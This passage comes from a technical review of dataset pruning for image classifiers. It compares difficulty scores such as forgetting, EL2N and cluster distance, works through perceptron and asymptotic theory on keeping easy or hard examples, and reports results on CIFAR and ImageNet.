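5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next-smallest band until none are left.

Suppose we want to keep 300 of 1,000 images, which are divided into bands of 10 hard, 100 medium and 890 easy ones. The hard band has an allowance of 100 but contains only 10 images, so we keep them all. That leaves 290 for the other two bands, an allowance of 145 each, so we keep all 100 medium images. The remaining 190 come from the easy band, about a fifth of its images. The result favours hard images, as deletion by score would, but still includes 190 from the dense region. With a single band and no cut-off, the procedure is the same as random removal.

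Zheng and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately, using forgetting scores on CIFAR-10.

| Removal rate | Random removal | Bands only | Hardest removed only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94.33% | 95.23% | 91.50% | 95.40% |
| 50% | 93.40% | 95.13% | 88.46% | 95.04% |
| 70% | 90.94% | 90.78% | 85.62% | 92.97% |
| 80% | 87.98% | 81.82% | 80.98% | 90.93% |
| 90% | 79.04% | 59.35% | 80.62% | 85.70% |

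When 90% of the images are removed, using the bands alone gives accuracy almost 20 points below random removal. Removing hard images alone gains less than 2 points over random removal, and combining the two gains 6.66. The bands need the cut-off because, as the three-band example shows, every image in a sparse band is kept. With only 5,000 places available, the hardest and oddest images then fill many of them.

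Coverage also improves, with the mean distance at 90% removal falling from 0.631 to 0.592. A random subset has about the same distance, 0.589, so the extra accuracy over random removal must come from which images fill the space. Choosing images from the whole range of difficulty isn't enough either. Zheng and colleagues also sampled images at random with hard ones more likely to be picked, and at 90% removal this gave 77.66% accuracy, slightly worse than sampling all images with equal probability.

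Once the selection includes easy images, the choice of score matters much less. With 90% of the images removed, the bands and cut-off give 85.70% accuracy with forgetting, 86.68% with EL2N, and 86.08% with AUM, which tracks an image's margin throughout training. EL2N and AUM on their own give 22.33% and 28.06%. In the rerun by Cho and colleagues, the remedy reaches 85.92% at 90% removed, close to the original result, but it beats the stronger random baseline by only 2.2 points.

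### Finding the right difficulty

Zheng and colleagues found the cut-off by grid search rather than from a formula, trying values in steps of ten percentage points and keeping the best.

| Removal rate | Cut-off, CIFAR-10 | Cut-off, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 70% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 30% | 50% |

Each value tried requires training another network, and with the number of steps fixed, each trial takes as much computation as training on the full set. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a more efficient search to future work. If the best value is chosen using the test set, the reported accuracy will also be slightly too high.

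Choi and colleagues used a single window of consecutive images in the difficulty ranking instead of the bands and the cut-off. They moved the window along the ranking in steps of 5% and trained a network on each window.

| Removal rate | Best window, counted from the hardest image | Accuracy | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% to 45% | 93.59% | 91.66% |
| 70% | 15% to 45% | 91.80% | 89.91% |
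| 80% | 25% to 45% | 89.06% | 86.87% |
| 90% | 50% to 60% | 82.67% | 78.43% |

The best images to keep are easier when less data is left. On CIFAR-100, removing 90% of the data leaves 50 images per class, and the best window then runs from 80% to 90%, close to the easy end. The 80% row also counts against a simple reading of coverage, because the best window contains none of the easiest 55% of the images and still beats a random subset by two points.

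To avoid training a network for every window, Choi and colleagues train one network briefly on a random subset of the intended size and use it to turn images into feature vectors. They then fit a linear classifier to those vectors for each window, which takes only a matrix calculation, and measure how well it classifies the full training set. This method picked windows within 0.4 points of the best at all four removal rates without using any test images.

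### Reversing the ranking

Freese and Theunissen removed training examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset until almost none were left. The artificial dataset has 10,000 training points in 100 dimensions, drawn from ten round clusters of different widths whose centres lie seven units apart. They averaged each forgetting and EL2N score over ten networks and trained three more networks at each removal rate. Their June 2026 paper presents the results as curves, with few exact figures.

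All three datasets contained redundant data, about 40% of the points in the artificial one. At extreme removal rates, random removal beat removal by both the usual ranking and its reverse. Removing examples by score eliminates one kind completely, while random removal leaves some of every kind. Freese and Theunissen infer that a very small training set needs a mixture of easy and hard examples, which the bands of Zheng and colleagues supply.

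They also report that reversing the ranking makes little difference at moderate removal rates. The CIFAR-10 figures of Zheng and colleagues don't support that as a general rule. With 30% of the images removed, deleting the hardest first gave 91.50% test accuracy and deleting the least forgotten first gave 95.36%.

### Wrong labels

The cut-off is also meant to remove mislabelled images, which make up a larger share of the dataset as easy images are deleted. Suppose 5,000 of CIFAR-10's training labels (10%) are wrong, and the score ranks those images as the hardest. Deleting the easiest half of the images leaves 20% of the remaining labels wrong. Deleting 75% raises that share to 40%, and deleting 90% leaves only mislabelled images.

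Real scores detect mislabeled examples imperfectly, but well enough that keeping the highest-scoring examples can greatly reduce accuracy. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, removed 75% of CIFAR-10 and trained a VGG-19 network on the rest. With clean labels, accuracy was 87.78% when they kept a random quarter and 83.58% when they kept the quarter with the highest EL2N scores. With 10% random wrong labels, accuracy was 81.84% for the random quarter and 27.53% for the EL2N quarter.

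They also work out when keeping the highest-scoring examples is sure to do harm. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, and let a be the share of the data kept. If A is at least 1 − a(1 − a), the kept set has at least as large a share of wrong labels as a random subset would, however common wrong labels are in the full set. For a = 0.25 the threshold is 0.8125, and in their main test A was above 0.92 for every score based on the loss. Keeping the highest-scoring examples is therefore a bad choice when the score is good at detecting wrong labels.

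Reversing the ranking and removing the hardest examples first worked for Freese and Theunissen when 30% of the labels were wrong. To see why, they compared each example's rank before and after they corrupted the labels. Mislabelled examples moved towards the hard end, while examples with unchanged labels mostly kept their order.

How well this works depends on how many labels are wrong. Horváth and colleagues used two versions of CIFAR-10, both built from labels that three people gave each image by hand. The first uses the majority label, which is wrong for 9% of the images. The second uses a wrong label wherever any of the three people gave one, which makes 40% of the labels wrong. The table shows accuracy after training on a quarter of the images.

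| Images kept | 9% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.38% | 62.30% |
| Hardest by EL2N | 47.99% | 5.36% |
| Easiest by AUM | 78.18% | 76.92% |
| Middle of the ranking | 86.54% | 66.79% |

The last row uses a score from Horváth and colleagues. Three small networks rank each image by difficulty, and the score is highest for images whose average rank is in the middle. The easiest quarter contains hardly any wrong labels in either version of the dataset. In the version with 9% wrong labels, it still does five points worse than a random quarter because the network learns too little from it. In the version with 40% wrong labels, it is the best choice by ten points. Of the images that EL2N kept, 31% had wrong labels in the 9% version and 92% in the 40% version. The 5.36% accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing because people consistently confuse particular classes,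 and the network learned their mistakes.

Forgetting scores give mixed results. Freese and Theunissen found that they failed with 30% wrong labels, much as EL2N did. Cho and colleagues gave 20% of CIFAR-100 wrong labels and deleted half of the images. Keeping the most-forgotten half gave 67.51% accuracy, better than a random half (58.13%) and even the full noisy set (65.28%), while EL2N gave 46.94%. The results may differ because the two teams score images that the network never learns differently. Freese and Theunissen give them an infinite score, as Toneva and colleagues did, so these images are removed last. Cho and colleagues describe a plain count of forgetting events, which gives these images a score of zero, so they are removed with the easiest ones.

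In the same test, the bands and cut-off of Zheng and colleagues gave 58.24% accuracy, no better than random removal. This is hard to explain, because the cut-off for CIFAR-100 at this removal rate is 20%, which should have removed most of the wrong labels.

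## Linear classifiers: what theory says about easy and hard examples

On CIFAR-10, training on the hardest images beats training on a random subset until about two-thirds of the data is removed, after which it does far worse. Experiments on deep networks can show where this reversal happens but don't easily explain it. For a linear classifier on artificial data, theorists can calculate the test error for any removal rate and dataset size. Sorscher and colleagues did this in 2022, and several later theories build on their model.

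### A teacher, a scoring model and a student

The classifier is a perceptron, which multiplies each of N input features by a weight, adds up the results, and answers +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the sum. The set-up uses three of them:

- The teacher, with weights T, defines the correct labels. Each of the P training inputs x is a list of N independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and its label is y = sign(T · x).
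- The scoring model, with weights J, gives each example its margin, y(J · x).
- The student trains from scratch on the hardest fraction f of the examples, those with the smallest margins, and finds the maximum-margin boundary.

The student's test error is the angle between its weights and the teacher's, divided by 180°, so a student that is 18° off misclassifies 10% of new inputs. The calculation lets P and N grow to infinity together while P/N, the number of examples per parameter, stays fixed. Simulations with only 200 weights agree closely with this calculation.

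In the first case, the scoring model is identical to the teacher, so it ranks the examples perfectly. Without selection, the student's error falls in proportion to N/P once data is plentiful, so doubling the number of examples halves the error. Random removal follows the same curve because a random subset is a smaller dataset of the same kind.

### Hard examples when data is plentiful, easy ones when it is scarce

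Sorscher and colleagues found that the best examples to keep depend on how much data there is to start with. Keeping the hardest examples does much better than random removal when there are many examples per parameter, but worse when there are few, and then keeping the easiest does better.

A simplified student shows why easy examples help when data is scarce. Suppose its weights are the sum of its training inputs, each multiplied by its label, which is roughly what a maximum-margin perceptron learns from very few examples. Each example then adds a useful part along the teacher's weights and a much larger part in a random direction. The random part is about equally long for every example, but the useful part is the example's margin, which is large for easy examples and close to zero for hard ones. The table gives the result for a student with 1,000 weights trained on 100 examples from a pool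 of 500.

| Examples kept | Average margin | Error of the simplified student |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.80 | 42% |
| Easiest fifth | 1.75 | 34% |
| Hardest fifth | 0.13 | 49% |

With plentiful data, the student's weight vector points in almost the same direction as the teacher's, and the student classifies easy examples correctly whether or not it trains on them. Its remaining mistakes lie in the narrow wedge between its decision boundary and the teacher's. Only examples in or near that wedge, which have small margins, can correct these mistakes.

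Sorscher and colleagues also calculated the best window of margins to keep. As the number of kept examples per parameter grows, this window moves gradually from the easy end through the middle to the hard end. Choi and colleagues' windows on CIFAR-10 moved the same way.

### Why a fixed share gives no lasting advantage

A rough argument explains the 1/(P/N) law and how selection can beat it. Let ε be the student's error and α the number of kept examples per parameter. A random new example falls in the wedge with probability ε, so useful examples become rarer as the student improves. If each useful example removes a fixed small fraction of the error, then, for some constant c,

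random examples: dε/dα = −ε²/c, which gives ε ≈ c/α

If instead every example were useful, the error would shrink by the same fraction each time:

only useful examples: dε/dα = −ε/c, which gives ε ∝ e^(−α/c)

Keeping the hardest 20% of the examples means keeping those in a band of fixed width around the teacher's boundary. At first the wedge between the student's and teacher's boundaries is wide compared with the band, and the error falls exponentially. Later the wedge becomes much narrower than the band, and most of the kept examples are outside it again. Sorscher and colleagues show that for any fixed fraction f of examples kept, the error eventually returns to the 1/α law, under which doubling the data only halves the error. The student still needs fewer examples than one trained on a random subset, but only by a constant factor.

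The exponential rate continues only if f shrinks as the dataset grows, so that the band narrows along with the wedge. The error then falls at least exponentially with the number of kept examples. But the pool has to grow much faster than the kept set, because a shrinking share of it is useful. Pruning therefore reduces the amount of training, but not the amount of data that someone has to collect, label and score.

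Selecting examples with the perfect score also gives the student information about the teacher. In random data, the information each new example adds about the teacher falls towards zero as 1/α. With a shrinking f, it approaches 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, which is more than the one bit that a label with two possible values can carry. The rest comes from the selection, since knowing that an example lies close to the teacher's boundary helps locate that boundary. Sorscher and colleagues attribute the faster-than-exponential fall in error in their model to this. In practice, nobody has a scoring model that already gives all the right answers.

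They found signs of the same behaviour in deep networks. They trained 300 additional ResNet-18 networks on SVHN to find the lowest error reachable at each dataset size, and an exponential curve fitted the results much better than a power law. Before plotting these errors against dataset size, they subtracted 1.1 percentage points, their estimate of the error that would remain with unlimited data. For the perceptron, this remaining error is zero because its teacher makes every label predictable.

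### When the scoring model is slightly wrong

A real scoring model's direction differs somewhat from the teacher's, by an angle θ. The examples with the smallest margins lie near the scoring model's boundary, and an input on that boundary is typically at a distance of sin θ from the teacher's boundary, or 0.17 for an angle of 10°. When more examples are deleted, the kept examples are closer to the scoring model's boundary but no closer to the teacher's.

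Sorscher and colleagues calculate how much of a large dataset can usefully be deleted. The middle column follows from the rule that error equals the angle divided by 180°.

| Angle between scoring model and teacher | Scoring model's own error | Smallest share worth keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | no limit |
| 10° | 5.6% | 24% |
| 20° | 11.1% | 46% |

The 24% can be checked by hand. With a perfect score, the hardest 24% of inputs are those within 0.30 of the teacher's boundary, and their mean squared distance from it is 0.030, which equals sin²(10°). A scoring model that is 10° off therefore can't be used to select examples that are, on average, closer to the boundary than the closest 24% of the pool, however many are deleted. For small angles this limit is proportional to θ, so halving the scoring model's error roughly halves the share that has to stay.

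A test on SVHN was consistent with this. With EL2N scores from a ResNet-18 trained for 4 passes through the data, the error followed a power law. With scores from a network trained for 40 passes, the error fell below that power law. Scoring early saves computation but may reduce how much data one can delete.

### Examples per parameter, and why the count does not transfer to deep networks

The perceptron results depend on the number of examples per parameter, so model size matters as much as dataset size. For example, if a student with 1,000 parameters has an error of 2.5% after training on 20,000 examples (20 per parameter), a student with 2,000 parameters trained on the same number of examples (10 per parameter) would have an error of 5%. The larger student would need 40,000 examples to reach 2.5%.

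Deleting examples also becomes riskier, because keeping a quarter of them now leaves 2.5 per parameter instead of 5, which is closer to the region where keeping the hardest examples is the wrong choice. For the same dataset and removal rate, it can therefore be better to keep the hardest examples when training a small perceptron and the easiest when training a large one.

It is tempting to apply this to a neural network by counting its weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images, or 0.005 images per weight. A perceptron with so little data would hardly do better than guessing, yet the network reaches 95% accuracy and can do without its easiest images. The count fails for at least two reasons:

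- In the perceptron, N is also the number of input features, and the teacher uses all of them. Doubling N therefore makes the task itself harder. Doubling the number of weights in a network leaves the photographs and their labels as they were.
- The data does not have to determine each weight of a network separately. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer, another type of image network, that had already trained on a much larger image collection, and continued its training on selected parts of CIFAR-10. Using 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat using all of it. The earlier training had already settled much of what the weights needed to encode.

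Sorscher and colleagues tested the switch between keeping easy and keeping hard examples in a ResNet-18 by varying the amount of data with the network fixed. They started from CIFAR-10 pools of different sizes, scored the images with EL2N averaged over ten networks, kept either the hardest or the easiest part, and trained a new network for 200 passes. Keeping easy images worked better for small pools and keeping hard images for large ones, much as in the perceptron. They report a map of error differences without accuracies, so the result confirms the direction of the switch but gives no threshold to apply elsewhere. They suggest that Toneva and colleagues and Paul and colleagues missed the switch because both groups started from large datasets.

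### Selection changes what the model learns

Ayed and Hayou reach a much more pessimistic verdict by asking a different question. They fix the model and the share r of the data to keep, let the number of examples n grow without limit, and ask whether the trained model becomes as good as that kind of model can be. They define two properties that a selection rule may have:

- A rule is valid if the expected loss of the trained model on new data approaches the lowest loss that any setting of the model's weights can reach.
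- A rule is consistent if, for every setting of the weights, the average loss on the kept examples approaches the expected loss on new data.

Consistency is a strictly stronger condition than validity. It also lets a developer compare several models by their loss on the kept data alone. Random removal is consistent by the law of large numbers.

Ayed and Hayou prove that when a rule keeps only one end of a ranking, the kept examples come to look, as n grows, like draws from the original distribution with everything on one side of a score threshold removed. The removed region stays missing however much data there is, and it grows as r shrinks. The model therefore learns the truncated distribution, whose best solution may differ from that of the original.

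In Ayed and Hayou's example, x is a number drawn evenly between −2.5 and 2.5, and the label is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and 0 otherwise. At x = 2, the label is 1 in 88% of cases. Over the whole range, about 25% of examples have the less likely label. A score that measures the distance between the label and the correct probability, as EL2N does, ranks all of these as harder than the rest. Keeping the hardest 20% therefore leaves only examples with the less likely label, and a model trained on them learns the rule backwards. In a 20-dimensional version with a million examples, they found that the loss gap did not close as the dataset grew.

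They call their general results "No Free Lunch" theorems. All three assume that the score varies continuously and has no large ties, so strictly they do not cover forgetting counts, which are whole numbers.

1. In a two-class problem, if the models under consideration can together approximate any continuous function, then for some of them the rule is not consistent.
2. If the score also depends on the label, and some inputs can carry either label, then for large enough models there is a share below which the rule is not valid. This covers wide or deep neural networks.
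3. For any such score and nearly any model, large or small, there is some data distribution for which the rule is not valid below a certain share. The proof puts most of the probability on examples that the score ranks as unimportant.

The second theorem does not state how large a model has to be, and Ayed and Hayou acknowledge that the required size could be unrealistically large. They therefore also tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Three scoring methods generally did worse than random removal once less than about 30% of the data remained, although one of them, computed after a single pass, came close to it.

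### Mixing random examples back in

Ayed and Hayou fix this problem by spending part of the budget on random examples from the discarded region and giving them extra weight. For example, with a million examples and a budget of 100,000, the score might pick 90,000, and the other 10,000 are drawn at random from the remaining 910,000. Each random example counts 91 times in the training loss because it represents 91 examples. These weights make the average loss correct again for every setting of the model's parameters, and the rule is consistent as long as some of the budget goes to random examples.

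A consistent rule isn't necessarily better than random removal. On the 20-dimensional data, the repaired rule needed a third to a half as many examples as random removal to reach the same error. But when it kept only 10% of the data, it did worse than random removal because the score no longer identified useful examples. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the repair improved all three scores at high removal rates. With a well-chosen mix, the scores could beat random removal, although the difference was not always significant. Finding the right mix takes extra training runs.

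### Why the two analyses disagree

The main reason is how the labels are assigned. In the perceptron model, the teacher determines every label, so an example close to the boundary is hard but correctly labelled. The second theorem requires inputs that can have either label, and the perceptron data has none. In the data of Ayed and Hayou, some of the hardest examples are hard because their labels are unlikely given their inputs, and selection by a label-based score favours exactly these examples.

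One of their experiments supports this reading. They trained a small three-layer network on three artificial datasets, each with a million examples and 1,000 features. In the first, a linear teacher supplied the labels, as in the perceptron model, and selecting examples by gradient length beat the power law once there was enough data. In the other two, the labels followed a nonlinear rule, with added noise in one, and the same selection method did badly when it kept 20% or less of the examples.

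The second reason is how f changes. In the perceptron model, the error still goes to zero with a fixed f, but no faster than 1/α. The exponential gain, which is the best result on clean data, requires f to shrink as the dataset grows. On data with unpredictable labels, a shrinking f eventually falls below the share at which the second theorem guarantees failure.

The two analyses also differ in that Sorscher's model gains weights as the number of training examples grows, while Ayed and Hayou keep the model's size fixed. They say their proof does not extend to a model that grows with the data, which is the more realistic case for large networks.

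### Labels from a faulty source

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, extend the linear model to training labels that come from an imperfect source, such as another model. They keep three directions apart: the true rule, the rule that produced the training labels, and the rule that scores the examples. Sorscher's version is the special case in which the first two coincide. They prove two results for the case of very plentiful data and a nearly perfect scoring model:

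- If the training labels are also nearly perfect, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error among all rules that keep the same share and treat both sides of the boundary alike.
- If the labels come from a shifted rule, keeping the easiest examples gives the lowest error.

Suppose the labelling rule is 20° off the true one, so that 11% of the labels are wrong. Most of the errors are near the true boundary, where a small tilt is enough to change the label. About 22% of the labels are wrong in the hardest half of the examples, and about 0.5% in the easiest half. Keeping the easy examples therefore filters out bad labels, which is a different benefit from the one it has when data is scarce. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Horváth and colleagues, where keeping the easiest quarter was the best choice when 40% of the labels were wrong.

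Dohmatob and colleagues ran simulations comparing keeping hard examples with random removal, using 100 or 5,000 examples and good or poor labels. Keeping the full set gave the lowest error in three of the four cases. A small set of hard examples beat it only with 5,000 examples and perfect labels. The size of that gain is hard to interpret because the stated settings put the scoring model parallel to the truth but at 60° to the labelling rule, which is impossible when the labels are perfect. The result may also depend on the squared loss that their student minimises. This loss penalises answers that are right by too wide a margin, so easy examples still affect the weights, whereas they have no effect on a maximum-margin student.

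They also tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, using a network's predictions as the labels. Keeping the easy examples worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on all 1.2 million. This broadly agrees with the theory, but the same network supplied both the labels and the scores, while the theorem for poor labels assumes a scoring model much better than the labelling rule. The theory itself covers only linear models with two classes and normally distributed inputs.

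### Scoring and training on the same data

Both theories treat the scoring model as a fixed direction, independent of the examples it ranks. In practice, people train it on the same dataset they then prune, so its scores depend on which examples that dataset happens to contain. Cui and Lu (2026), in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*, calculate the test error for this case, where a linear classifier is trained on the data, its predictions determine which examples are kept, and a second classifier is trained on those.

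Cui and Lu studied an example in which two classes form round clouds of points that overlap so much that even the best possible classifier gets 21% of new points wrong. They trained a logistic classifier, the standard linear model that outputs probabilities, on all the points, then trained a second one on only the points farther than a chosen distance from the first one's boundary. For some distances, removing the hard points near the boundary made the second classifier more accurate than the first. They explain that points far from the boundary show more clearly where the centres of the clouds are. Near the boundary, the two classes are almost equally likely, so a label there gives little information.

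In a second example, they flipped 20% of the labels at random and discarded every point that the first classifier got wrong. Many of the discarded points had flipped labels, even though the first classifier had trained on those labels. The second classifier was again more accurate than the first.

Keeping easy points works less well when labels are limited. Cui and Lu studied a fixed number of labels, some of which must be used to train the scoring model. With as many unlabelled points as features, and a scoring model that knew the true boundary, labelling the points far from the boundary (the easy ones) gave a lower error than labelling those near it. When the scoring model had to learn from some of the few labels available, labelling the far points was consistently worse, probably because it reinforced the scoring model's mistakes. In the perceptron theory, keeping easy examples is better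 when data is scarce, but that is also when a good score is hardest to obtain. With eight points per feature and labels for 30% of the points, a mixture of the nearest and farthest points could do better than either alone.

Cui and Lu caution that they obtained the improvements over the full dataset using the same weak penalty on large weights for both the full and the reduced data. Such a penalty is a common guard against overfitting, and a stronger one might have improved the classifier trained on the full dataset. Nobody has worked out in general whether deleting examples still helps when each classifier uses the penalty strength that works best for it.

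## ImageNet: a large, already filtered dataset

ImageNet has 1,281,167 training photographs, about 25 times as many as CIFAR-10, spread over 1,000 classes. Each class has about 1,280 images, fewer than in CIFAR-10 but more than in CIFAR-100. Sorscher and colleagues say ImageNet may be harder to prune than other datasets because its creators had already filtered out uninformative images. Researchers have removed between 10% and 30% of it with little or no loss of accuracy, and larger removals have reduced accuracy more.

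ImageNet accuracy is reported as top-1, the share of test images for which the network's first choice is correct, or top-5, the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices. Top-5 figures are higher, so the two can't be compared directly.

*Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets* (Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio, 2019) gave the first estimate of how much of ImageNet is redundant. It used clustering to find a subset that did better than a random one, and concluded that at least 10% of both ImageNet and CIFAR-10 was redundant. *Training Data Subset Search with Ensemble Active Learning* (Chitta, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) raised the figure for ImageNet to 20%. It trained an ensemble of networks and built a subset by adding 200,000 images at a time, choosing those on which the ensemble was uncertain. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting 80% of ImageNet had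 top-1 accuracy half a percentage point higher than one trained on the full dataset. But training a large ensemble takes far more computation than the smaller dataset saves in one training run.

### Ten scores on the same benchmark

Sorscher and colleagues compared ten scores under one training recipe, using a ResNet-50 that reaches 90.85% top-5 accuracy when trained on the full dataset. Eight of the scores already existed. They include memorisation, forgetting, the number of networks out of ten that misclassify an image, and EL2N computed from one network or from twenty. They also include influence, which measures how much a training image raises the probability of the correct answer on a test image, summarised by its maximum or by the sum of its absolute values. The other two scores measure the distance from an image to a typical image. For every score, they removed the easiest images first.

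| Score | 20% removed | 30% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 90.66% | 89.84% | 89.03% |
| Distance to class centre | 90.53% | 89.36% | 88.93% |
| Distance to cluster centre (no labels) | 90.47% | 89.46% | 88.55% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 90.31% | 89.33% | 89.36% |
| EL2N, one network | 90.31% | 89.82% | 88.48% |
| Influence, sum | 90.22% | 88.62% | 88.08% |
| Forgetting | 90.12% | 89.49% | 89.11% |
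| Random removal | 89.88% | 89.11% | 88.21% |
| Influence, maximum | 89.80% | 88.68% | 88.06% |
| EL2N, twenty networks | 89.70% | 90.35% | 88.67% |
| Errors among ten networks | 89.06% | 88.68% | 88.48% |

Retraining the same network with a new random seed changes its accuracy by up to about 0.54 points in either direction (two standard deviations). With 20% of the images removed, five scores keep accuracy within 0.54 points of the full dataset's, and random removal does not. With 30% removed, only EL2N computed from twenty networks does, although it did worse than random removal at 20%. Most entries in the table come from a single trained network, so much of their ordering may be due to chance.

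The scores also differed in which images they rated easy. Only EL2N, memorisation and the count of errors among ten networks gave fairly similar rankings, with rank correlations above 0.7. Even so, with 20% of the images removed, memorisation performed best and the error count worst.

Sorscher and colleagues conclude that most scores developed on small datasets scale poorly to ImageNet. Their perceptron theory offers one reason, since a less accurate score requires keeping a larger share of the data. The ensemble uncertainty result points to another. The score they received from Chitta and colleagues marked 80% of the images as important but did not rank them. It still gave the highest accuracy with 40% of the images removed, even though half of those had to come from the unranked 80%.

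### Distance to the nearest cluster centre

The label-free score rests on the idea that an image is easy if it resembles many others. Sorscher and colleagues compute it in four steps:

1. Run every image through SwAV, a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet without labels, and record the activations of a late layer as a list of numbers.
2. Group these lists into k clusters with k-means. This method assigns each image to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the groups settle.
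3. Give each image its cosine distance to the nearest centre, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists.
4. Delete the images with the smallest distances.

For a centre at (4, 3), an image at (3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 24/25, so its distance is 0.04. An image at (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 20/25, so its distance is 0.20, and it is removed after the first image. The images closest to a centre are near-duplicates of one another, and those farthest away look unusual.

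This score does about as well as memorisation until 20% to 30% of the images are gone, and it takes much less computation. Averaging it over five networks trained with different seeds made no difference, so one network is enough. The variant that uses labels, with one centre per class that is the average of all the images in the class, does about equally well.

Sorscher and colleagues used k = 1,000 clusters, the number of classes, and report that any k within a factor of ten works about as well. Their figures support this only for larger k. With 20% of the images removed, accuracy was 90.56% for k = 1,000 and 90.57% for k = 10,000, but 89.48% for k = 100, which is lower than with random removal. Someone with an unlabelled dataset would not know the number of classes, so it seems safer to choose too many clusters than too few.

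### Equal passes, equal steps and equal hours

In most of the ImageNet experiments, Sorscher and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed, so training on fewer images also meant fewer updates. To test how much of the accuracy gap came from the missing updates, they removed 20% of the images by cluster distance and restored the updates in stages by training for more passes.

| Lost updates restored | Updates, relative to the full dataset | Top-5 accuracy |
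|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90.20% |
| 20% | 84% | 90.41% |
| 40% | 88% | 90.48% |
| 60% | 92% | 90.56% |
| 80% | 96% | 90.45% |
| 100% | 100% | 90.50% |

Longer training seems to help by about 0.3 points, and the benefit levels off once about half the lost updates are restored, which cuts the computation saved from 20% to about 10%. The gain is smaller than the variation between seeds, although all five longer runs did better than the shortest one. The paper is inconsistent about the training behind its curves of error against dataset size. According to one appendix, every dataset size gets the same number of update steps, but according to another, all the main ImageNet experiments use the same number of passes over the data. It is therefore unclear how long the models in those curves were trained.

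Liu and Han also counted selection time on ImageNet, giving each method about 17 hours on one GPU to select images and train a ResNet-18. Herding, the strongest selection method here, picks images whose average features stay close to the average of the full set.

| Training images | Passes | Selection (hours) | Training (hours) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 44 | 0 | 17.1 | 66.17% |
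| Random 70%, balanced by class | 63 | 0 | 17.4 | 65.83% |
| Half, chosen by herding | 59 | 5.5 | 11.8 | 64.12% |
| Half, chosen by forgetting | 64 | 4.6 | 12.8 | 63.24% |
| Half, chosen by EL2N | 40 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 61.30% |

Training on the full dataset for fewer passes gave the highest accuracy. EL2N did worst partly because its ten scoring networks take longer to train than the final network. The forgetting and EL2N rows come from one seed each, but they trail the top row by far more than the differences of around 0.1 points between seeds that Liu and Han measured for the other methods. With about 10 hours per method, the order was the same, and the full dataset reached 64.77% against 63.76% for a random half.

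### Scores based on uncertainty

Forgetting and EL2N tend to keep mislabelled images. In *Large-scale Dataset Pruning with Dynamic Uncertainty*, He, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this by keeping the images for which the network's predictions vary most. They record the probability p that the network gives to the correct class after each pass through the training data, take the standard deviation of p over every ten successive passes, and average these values over all of training. An easy image has a steady, high p and a mislabelled one often has a steady, low p, so both get low scores and are deleted. The deleted hard images included a cowboy boot labelled "buckle".

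He and colleagues tested the score by training a Swin-T, a small vision transformer, for 300 passes over the data. Its top-1 accuracy was 79.54% with 25% of ImageNet removed and 79.58% with the full dataset. For a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, the figures were 78.77% and 78.79%. They also report no loss of accuracy from removing 25% of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of 14 million images. When they removed half of ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version, random removal beat every other score except one that keeps images at a middling distance from their class centre. Computing the scores takes a complete training run, and four later runs with 25% of the images removed would save as much computation.

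Cho and colleagues wanted a score that was ready earlier. They noticed that uncertainty measured partway through training is highest for fairly easy images, since the network learns those first and its predictions for them move first. Their score therefore multiplies uncertainty by difficulty within each window of passes:

score = (1 − average p) × standard deviation of p

If two images both have a standard deviation of 0.2, the one with an average p of 0.3 scores 0.14 and the one with an average p of 0.8 scores 0.04. An image that the network never learns, with an average p of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02, scores 0.019. Computing the score takes 60 of the usual 90 training passes.

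Like other scores, this one fails at high removal rates if only the highest-scoring images are kept. Cho and colleagues therefore draw images at random, with probabilities that depend on both the score and the average p. The dependence on average p follows a beta distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Its centre is near the average p of the top-scoring image at low removal rates and moves towards 1 as more data is removed. For example, if the top-scoring image has an average p of 0.3 and the constant that sets the speed of this shift is 4, the centre is at 0.31 with 30% removed and at 0.76 with 90% removed. Smaller subsets therefore contain a larger share of easy images, much as the best windows on CIFAR-10 moved towards the easy end.

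They trained a ResNet-34, which reaches 73.1% top-1 accuracy on the full dataset.

| Method | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 72.2% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 52.3% |
| EL2N | 72.2% | 67.2% | 48.8% | 12.9% |
| Dynamic uncertainty | 70.9% | 68.3% | 63.5% | 49.0% |
| Bands and cut-off (Zheng and colleagues) | 72.3% | 70.5% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| Difficulty × uncertainty, highest scores kept | 72.8% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 53.1% |
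| Difficulty × uncertainty, with sampling | 73.3% | 72.3% | 69.4% | 60.0% |

With 30% of the images removed, the last method matches the accuracy of the full dataset. With 90% removed, it beats random removal by 7.7 points but is 13.1 points below the full dataset. The score alone accounts for 0.8 of the 7.7 points, and the sampling, which puts easier images back, accounts for the other 6.9.

The 60% result saves little computation in a single run. Scoring takes 60 passes over the full dataset, and training for 90 passes over a tenth of it adds the equivalent of 9 more. Liu and Han's smaller network reached 66.17% after 44 passes over the full dataset.

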